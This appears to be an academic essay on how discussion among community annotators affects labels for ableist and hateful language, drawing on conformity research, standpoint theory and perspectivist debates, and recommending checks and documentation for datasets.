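People sometimes go along with a group that they think is wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments from the 1950s in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of several lines matched another in length. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, on the researcher's instructions, participants repeated it about a third of the time. They rarely made such mistakes alone, and they conformed much less when they could write their answers privately. Annotators may well conform in the same way when a group discusses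 whether a sentence is ableist.

Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their procedure discouraged this kind of pressure, because groups that started with a two-to-one split adopted the majority's label only about half the time. But the other half includes groups that failed to agree. If 50 groups in 100 adopted the majority's label, 40 stayed divided and 10 adopted the dissenter's label, the result would pass the researchers' test even though the majority won five times as often as the dissenter. The private final answers and the "irresolvable" option are better reasons to think that the procedure reduced pressure.

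Differences in status may add to the pressure. The newcomer in the study by Baes and colleagues was a doctoral student on a team that included professors. The student found stigma in about 100 of the 150 texts in the third round, but only 87 of the 470 texts in the whole benchmark ended up with that label, so at least 13 of the student's labels were overturned, and probably many more. The others may have had better arguments, but the final labels would look the same if the student had deferred to them.

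However, Schaekermann's groups were more likely to agree, and to agree on the correct answer, when some members wrote much more than others. The person who wrote the most may have been the one who had found the evidence. This is less reassuring for disputes about what counts as harmful, where the most talkative person doesn't necessarily know more.

Fatigue is another source of false disagreement and possibly of false agreement. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes annotators who judged the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In later batches, some labelled on "autopilot" and kappa fell. Their most common confusion, between "negative" and "neutral", stayed stable, while confusion across all the labels increased. Such a general increase is a useful warning sign of fatigue, since a real ambiguity should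 affect particular labels. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which covers arguments with unstated premises, similarly reports that one annotator's errors clustered towards the end of each set.

Both projects studied labelling rather than meetings, but a tired annotator could easily accept a colleague's label to finish a meeting sooner, which would raise agreement while making the labels worse. A strict time limit may not solve this. Schaekermann and colleagues cite earlier research in which time limits led people to exchange fewer arguments and polarised the discussion.

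Discussion can also move a group towards a more extreme version of what its members already thought, which psychologists call group polarisation. In a French experiment from 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that students who already admired Charles de Gaulle admired him more after talking in groups. With a yes-or-no label, this might change only the annotators' confidence, but it matters more when the labels distinguish between degrees of harm. Three annotators who each lean towards "implicitly ableist" could talk themselves into "explicitly ableist" while agreeing perfectly both before and after the discussion.

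### Checks a project can run, and what they cost

Most of the useful checks take little time. The table is based on a hypothetical pair of annotators who label 100 sentences and disagree on 52. Labelling a sentence takes each person one minute, and discussing it takes the pair five minutes.

| Check | What it can show | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Save the labels from before the discussion | How much the annotators agreed independently | None |
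| Publish the labels from before and after | Which labels the discussion changed | Very little |
| Record the reasons | Whether a fact, a rule or a compromise settled the dispute | About 2 hours, at two minutes per disputed sentence |
| Allow "no consensus" | Which sentences remained disputed | None |
| Have a second community panel label and discuss the sentences | Whether another panel reaches the same labels | About 12 hours |
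| Ask the first panel again after a few weeks | Whether the annotators still hold the agreed view | About 3 hours |

Publishing both sets of labels may need care in a small community, because readers might recognise who held an unpopular view. Giving annotators pseudonyms helps, but not if everyone knows who took part. A "no consensus" label, as in the three-stage procedure for speech clips, is easy to offer and gives annotators one less reason to give way.

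Writing down reasons may improve the labels as well as document them. In the project on unstated premises, Krippendorff's alpha for three annotators rose from 0.018 in the first training set to 0.454 in the third. The first improvement came when annotators had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion. Other changes to the guidelines probably contributed to the later gains.

The second panel is the most expensive check, at about $240 if annotators earn $20 an hour. For a small community, finding the people may be harder than paying them. The panel doesn't have to label the whole dataset, since a random sample of 100 sentences is enough to measure agreement between panels to within about 9 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues had 12 of their 107 chess dialogues annotated again and found kappas of 0.92, 0.72 and 0.61 for three questions, so even a small sample can show which question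 people answer least consistently.

A project should decide what it wants the second panel to test. If the members only read the first panel's guidelines and label alone, they test whether the written rules are sufficient. If they also discuss their disagreements, they test whether the whole procedure produces similar labels with different people. A project could run both tests in that order, as long as it saves the labels the second panel made before its discussion.

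The retest could help to distinguish persuasion from deference. Suppose that Ben first labelled a sentence "not ableist" and changed his answer during a meeting with Ana. If he labels it alone a month later and still says "ableist", she probably persuaded him. If he goes back to "not ableist", he may only have given way. But Ben may change some answers anyway, as the crowd workers in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues did with about a quarter of theirs. The retest therefore also needs sentences that the pair never discussed, to show whether he reverses the discussed labels more often than the others. The crowd workers' consistency did not fall further after the first two weeks, so a two-week wait may be long enough.

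Annotators can also hold the discussion before the main work begins. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency* (2026), a pilot with about 50 samples exposed unclear rules, which were revised before five annotators labelled each item independently. This keeps much of the benefit of discussion and leaves the final labels independent, but annotators cannot share knowledge about a phrase that first appears in the main dataset.

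The paper argues that the remaining disagreements did not come from unclear guidelines, because all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence. Five annotators choosing at random among the five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time, and a misleading rule would be more likely to split them between two labels than to make all five choose differently.

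### When a reasoned label may be better than a repeatable one

Some researchers would object that replicability is the wrong goal for interpretive work. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues argue that a "correct" label may come from interpretation and deliberation, even if it does not strictly follow fixed instructions. For example, a computer could apply the rule that every text containing a slur is hateful, with almost perfect repeatability, but it would mislabel every friendly use of a reclaimed slur. A panel that discussed each case could produce better labels, even if a second panel would decide some cases differently.

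Their own results, however, do not show a trade-off between deliberation and agreement. The annotators received about four and a half hours of group training, then labelled 11,973 comments for qualities such as curiosity and moral outrage. On the five qualities that the researchers could compare with earlier crowd work, the annotators' alphas ranged from 0.44 to 0.63, compared with 0.19 to 0.31 for the crowd workers. The comparison is loose because the crowd workers labelled different comments and had no contact with the researchers. The annotators also met every week, so their higher alphas do not show that another group would agree with them. The method was also expensive, since eight people working 17 hours a week for ten weeks at the starting wage of $15 an hour would earn about $20,000.

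Low agreement between panels does not prove a label wrong, because one panel may include somebody who knows what a phrase means and the other may not. But other people can check whether this explains a disagreement only if the panel recorded its reasons, and many datasets contain only the labels.

Recorded reasons allow a fairer test. A second panel could label the sentences alone, then read the first panel's arguments for both sides without learning which side won. If its members then moved towards the first panel's label, as they might after learning about the film *I Am Autism*, the panels would have disagreed mainly because the second lacked relevant knowledge. If they understood every argument and still disagreed, as they might over the word "aspie", the first panel's label could still be a reasonable interpretation, but the project would have no grounds for marking the second panel's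 answer as an error.

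## Whose view an agreed label represents

If a panel's label is one reasonable interpretation among several, its users need to know whose interpretation it is. Standpoint theory, a feminist account of how social position affects knowledge, gives the best-developed reasons for asking the targeted group. It also gives reasons not to treat a label agreed on by two autistic annotators as the judgment of autistic people as a group.

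### What standpoint theory implies for labelling

Standpoint theory grew out of the Marxist argument that workers are better placed than owners to understand capitalism. In *The Feminist Standpoint*, Hartsock (1983) adapted that argument to the position of women. Later versions differ, but they share the claim that knowledge is socially situated, meaning that people's place in society affects what they notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* gives the example of two people approaching a building. One sees an entrance, while the other, who uses a wheelchair, sees a flight of stairs and no ramp. It follows that a non-autistic adjudicator is no more neutral about ableism than an autistic annotator.

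Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argues that when scientists with different values repeat an experiment, differences in their results tend to reveal the influence of those values, but not of assumptions they all share. High agreement between annotators can hide a shared assumption in the same way. If five non-autistic annotators all assume that curing autism would be good, they will all label a sentence calling for a cure as not harmful. A community panel can have this problem too, since autistic graduate students from one department may share beliefs that other autistic people would dispute.

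Standpoint theorists also claim that marginalised people are better placed to notice certain things. People with little power often have to understand those with more, who can get by without understanding them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Māori, who had to learn English while the colonisers did not have to learn Māori. Autistic people similarly have to learn how non-autistic people talk, which may help them recognise an insult that the speaker considers a neutral description.

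In Harding's account, marginalised lives supply the problems for research, "not the solutions", and anybody can take up those problems. Marx and Engels, for example, were not factory workers. An autistic annotator might be the first to ask whether "high functioning" is demeaning, but other people can then examine the answer. Her account is a good reason to have the community write definitions and record its reasoning, but a weaker reason to accept a label just because of who chose it.

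The strongest argument for discussion comes from the claim that a standpoint is an achievement: everyone has a perspective, but a group develops a standpoint only by working out together how society shapes its members' lives and beliefs. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, illustrates the difference with Elsabeth, a student who uses a wheelchair and answers a survey about access to her college. She knows which floors lack automatic door buttons because she needs them. That knowledge gives her an advantage over other students, but it isn't yet a standpoint. She might develop one by discovering that trans students share her need for a safe bathroom, or that her shame about her body comes from other people's ideals.

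A silent vote collects only what each annotator had already worked out. Discussion also lets annotators compare experiences and question beliefs they had never examined, as the six who redesigned their labels did when they talked about neuronormativity. But for Milanovich, a standpoint comes from political or intellectual struggle, so a panel is unlikely to achieve one in a single labelling meeting. The activists who labelled the Uli dataset probably already had one. Recruiting by identity is therefore not enough to ensure that annotators have a standpoint. Someone diagnosed with autism last month has relevant experience but may never have discussed it with another autistic person.

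### What most members believe

The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright objects to the achievement requirement. Milanovich reports that Bright fears it lets academics decide in advance what marginalised people ought to believe, so that achieving a standpoint means agreeing with "people with humanities Ph.Ds". He proposes defining a group's standpoint as the view that would win a vote among all its affected members, and uses Condorcet's theorem to argue that this view would give the group an advantage in knowledge.

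AUTALIC shows why Bright's worry is serious. Its orientation taught annotators to reject the medical model of autism before they labelled anything, so an autistic annotator who accepted that model would have had to set it aside or go against the training. Milanovich replies that standpoint theory doesn't fix its conclusions in advance, and that people remain free to reject any particular analysis. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a labelling project can use it only if its annotators can change the definitions, as they could in the label redesign.

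Milanovich has a good objection to Bright's alternative. Members of a marginalised group absorb misinformation and prejudice like everyone else, including prejudice against themselves, so a vote will confirm any false belief that most of them share.

A possible example comes from Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), who asked crowd workers in *Label from Somewhere* how fair a skincare advertisement was that promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One Black woman wrote that it made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. A white woman objected that it told her she wasn't pretty enough. A vote would probably count the first response as approval, but a conversation might bring out the unhappiness behind it. The first woman might still like the advertisement afterwards, and nobody else would be entitled to overrule her.

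Bright and Milanovich are partly answering different questions. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of autistic people consider "high functioning" harmless, while a panel that has studied the term's history labels it ableist. The survey shows what autistic people think, and the panel offers an argument about the term's effects. Both could be useful, but presenting the panel's argument as a survey result would make the dataset misleading.

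### Whether ableism is a matter of opinion

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, reject the idea that all annotators' views about hate are equally valid. They distinguish "isms", such as racism and sexism, from offence. Offence is personal, but whether a text contains a stereotype is not, because stereotypes are shared cultural beliefs that researchers can catalogue. An annotator may miss the sexism in "women need to be protected" because it sounds kind. Another may recognise the stereotype but refuse to call it sexist because they agree with it. If a project stores these labels as valid opinions, it counts the first annotator's oversight and the second's evasion as perspectives.

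They recommend asking separately whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group and how offensive it is. Ana, Ben and Carla could all agree that the train sentence draws on the stereotype of autistic people as rigid about their interests. Ana might find it offensive and Carla might not, and the dataset could record both answers without anyone having to give way.

However, the stereotype question is too broad, because it also covers texts that reject a stereotype, such as "People wrongly assume that autistic people have no empathy." Annotators would therefore have to decide whether a text endorses the stereotype, and for the train sentence that may still depend on whether the brother is autistic. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that cultural norms have unclear boundaries and that communities have to keep negotiating them. This supports settling disagreement by discussion, since contested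 items are usually near those boundaries.

They also interpret standpoint theory more strictly than Harding does. Citing one of her earlier books, they write that annotators can largely only "be competent within their own lived experiences", regardless of training. But in her 1993 essay, Harding stresses that people can learn to think from lives unlike their own, and notes that many theorists who started from the work of mothering were not mothers. The ModelCitizens results fit Harding's view better, because training on outsiders' labels produced most of the improvement in predicting members' labels. But Cercas Curry and colleagues cite research in which white annotators were far worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism, so the gap between outsiders and members may be much wider for some kinds of harm.

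Perspectivists want projects to keep each annotator's label because the differences between labels contain information. In their review, Munir and colleagues describe "jury learning", which lets a developer choose the demographic make-up of a simulated jury and see how its verdicts change. Changing the jury altered 14% of toxicity decisions. A developer with only one agreed label per text could not make that comparison.

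Cercas Curry and her colleagues could ask why a dataset should preserve the label of someone who approves of the stereotype. The best reply is that keeping a label doesn't mean endorsing it. Even if there is a right answer about whether a sentence is ableist, annotators can get it wrong, and separate labels make their errors easier to find. But a developer who trains or scores a classifier eventually has to choose whose labels count. Keeping the labels separate postpones that choice and lets other people make it differently.

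The two sides are closer than they first appear. Cercas Curry and colleagues want projects to take a dissenting minority seriously when it has experience that the majority lacks, which requires recording who dissented. Munir and colleagues warn of a "consensus trap" but still favour structured discussion. They cite research on conflict zones, where disagreement about hate speech can reach 71%, and argue that only deliberation among local experts can resolve it. This overstates the case for deliberation, which may leave people divided. A project can still accept both arguments by publishing the original labels alongside the agreed ones.

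### Whether a few members can speak for a group

Essentialism is the belief that all members of a group share some nature that gives them the same outlook. If it were true, any two autistic people could report the autistic view. Critics often accuse standpoint theory of essentialism. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, answers that everyone in the debate agrees the theory must neither assume essentialism nor claim that oppressed people automatically know better. Researchers have to find out which features of a person's position matter for a particular question.

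Harding similarly denies that there is a typical woman's life, and says that feminist knowledge comes from women whose lives are in some respects opposed. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, a group needs shared experiences to develop a standpoint, but concentrating on them can hide important differences. Standpoint theorists respond that there are many standpoints, such as the Black feminist ones that Patricia Hill Collins and bell hooks developed. A dataset with one label per sentence can't reflect this variety unless it also records which standpoint each label comes from.

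Some postmodernist critics go further and argue that categories such as "woman" are too fluid to support any standpoint. Standpoint theorists reply that without the category, people lose a way to describe the oppression women experience. This reply is particularly convincing for harmful language, because someone who uses "autistic" as an insult relies on the category, however blurred its boundaries are.

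A few annotators may not need to speak for their whole group. Milanovich argues that a description of a group's position can be informative without representing every member. For example, two autistic annotators can explain that a phrase has a demeaning history, which does not depend on what other autistic people think of the phrase. However, they cannot show how many autistic people would object to it.

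Small panels are also likely to leave out people who face a further disadvantage within the group. If such people make up 10% of a community, a randomly chosen panel of two will include none of them 81% of the time (0.9²), and a panel of six 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A panel would need 29 people for a 95% chance of including at least one. Actual panels are not chosen at random, and recruitment can make these odds worse.

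### Who is in the room, and who runs it

Many of the community annotators in these projects are students, researchers or activists whom the teams found through universities and professional networks. Standpoint theory partly supports recruiting them this way. Collins argues that Black feminist academics can be "outsiders within", who know how academia works but also see it from the margins. An autistic graduate student may know both how researchers write about autism and what it is like to be written about. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes women scientists who suppress part of themselves to seem professional, and an autistic student may do the same in front of a supervisor.

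The comparison by Patton and colleagues suggests that students without lived experience should not be used as substitutes for the community. It does not show how well students who do have that experience represent members outside the university. Those students share the community's identity, but they may also share their department's vocabulary and politics.

*From Granular Grief to Binary Belief* describes a label redesign in a project that searched for posts containing the r-word. Most of the annotators were graduate students, who could judge the word as neurodivergent people, but probably not as people with intellectual disabilities, whom it most directly insults. This gap is hard to close because written tasks and long video meetings exclude many people with intellectual disabilities. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that experts often overestimate how well this group understands simplified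 texts, so asking a specialist to answer for them is a poor solution. They also mention spoken labels for farmers who cannot read, an idea that a project on the r-word could borrow.

The researcher has more influence over the result than any single annotator. Researchers usually choose the sentences, write the first definition and train the annotators. They may also run the discussion and decide which reasons to publish. Munir and colleagues report that paid annotators in the Global South sometimes suppress their own views and guess what the client wants, because they fear losing their pay. A student annotator who hopes for authorship or a reference has a similar motive, even if the student and the researcher are both autistic.

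When the researchers do the labelling themselves, as in the speech study and *ABLEIST*, annotators don't have to please a client. But then the people best placed to challenge the definition are the ones who wrote it. A project can reduce both problems by choosing a facilitator who supervises none of the annotators and by letting the panel reconsider the definition. Munir and colleagues recommend that annotators help write the guidelines and keep a log of how they interpreted unclear cases.

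### What the work asks of annotators

Annotators can also examine how their position affects their judgments. Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and the skincare advertisement, highlight the passages that mattered, and say which parts of their identity or background had influenced them. The researchers then interviewed five of the workers. One had rated the job advertisement "very fair" but, on reflection, noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people. Another admitted having no first-hand understanding of disability and overlooking disabled people's needs.

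Such admissions would help a panel see where it needs somebody else. The study can't establish that reflecting on identity changed workers' minds, since it had no group that only reread the texts. The identity tags were also an unreliable record. One worker criticised the skincare advertisement mainly for excluding people on low incomes, but tagged the passage "gender". Written reasons are therefore more informative than a list of identities.

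The reflection took time and could be painful. Workers spent an average of 32 minutes on the whole task, which at £9 an hour comes to £4.80 for two texts. One interviewee found it emotional to return to childhood memories, and another felt guilty about the advantages of being white. Some workers wrote very little, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a choice to hold back, though those workers could also have been rushing.

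Unlike those workers, who were reading advertisements, community annotators read abuse aimed at people like themselves, and discussing it adds to the strain. A pair has to reread every sentence they disagree on, which for the two autistic annotators was more than half of the sentences. An annotator who recognises a harm that the others missed must also explain why it hurts, perhaps by describing something that happened to them. The only trans member of a panel may have to do this for every disputed sentence about trans people. An annotator who gives way may be tired of explaining rather than persuaded.

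Munir and colleagues want annotators to be able to refuse work without losing ratings or future jobs. On a small panel, annotators should also be able to skip a sentence, or leave its discussion, without giving the group a reason. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest a separate option for annotators who lack the experience to judge an item. Keeping these options separate helps the project distinguish sentences that people find burdensome to read from those that require recruiting annotators with different experience. Pay also affects who takes part. AUTALIC's volunteers received authorship but no money, which favours people who can afford to work unpaid and have a use for an academic publication.

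### What a dataset should state

Wang and colleagues found that 23 of the 135 hate speech datasets they surveyed had no reported definition of what the annotators were looking for. They argue that no definition of hate speech can cover everything, so researchers should document their own assumptions and value judgments. Users of labels from a community panel need at least the following information.

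| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many annotators belonged to each targeted group, and which targeted groups had no annotator | "Neurodivergent" does not reveal how many annotators were autistic |
| How the project found the annotators, and whether they worked or studied under the researchers | Users can judge who was likely to be missing and who had reason to defer |
| Who wrote the definition, what the training taught, and whether annotators could change either | The label may reflect the researchers' view as much as the panel's |
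| Who ran the discussion, and whether that person had a say in the labels | A facilitator can influence every disputed item |
| Whether the label reports a common opinion or the panel's own reasoned judgment | A small panel cannot measure opinion in a community |
| When and where the annotators worked | Munir and colleagues warn that labels stay fixed while norms change |
| The first labels, the reasons and the unresolved items | Users can see whose view prevailed and dispute the result |

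Some of this information could expose the annotators. Arzberger and colleagues warn that details that seem harmless separately can together identify a person. On a panel of two, "an autistic doctoral student" may be enough for anyone who knows the research group to identify the annotator. Destroying the personal data, as AUTALIC's researchers did, removes the risk but leaves users without the answers they need. A safer compromise is to describe the panel as a whole and let its members approve the wording before publication.

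A short statement could cover most of the table for the train sentence: "Three autistic graduates, all former students of the lead researcher, labelled this sentence in 2026 using a definition the researcher wrote. They split two to one, then agreed on 'ableist' in a discussion the researcher led. None of them has an intellectual disability. The label is their judgment, and we did not survey other autistic people."
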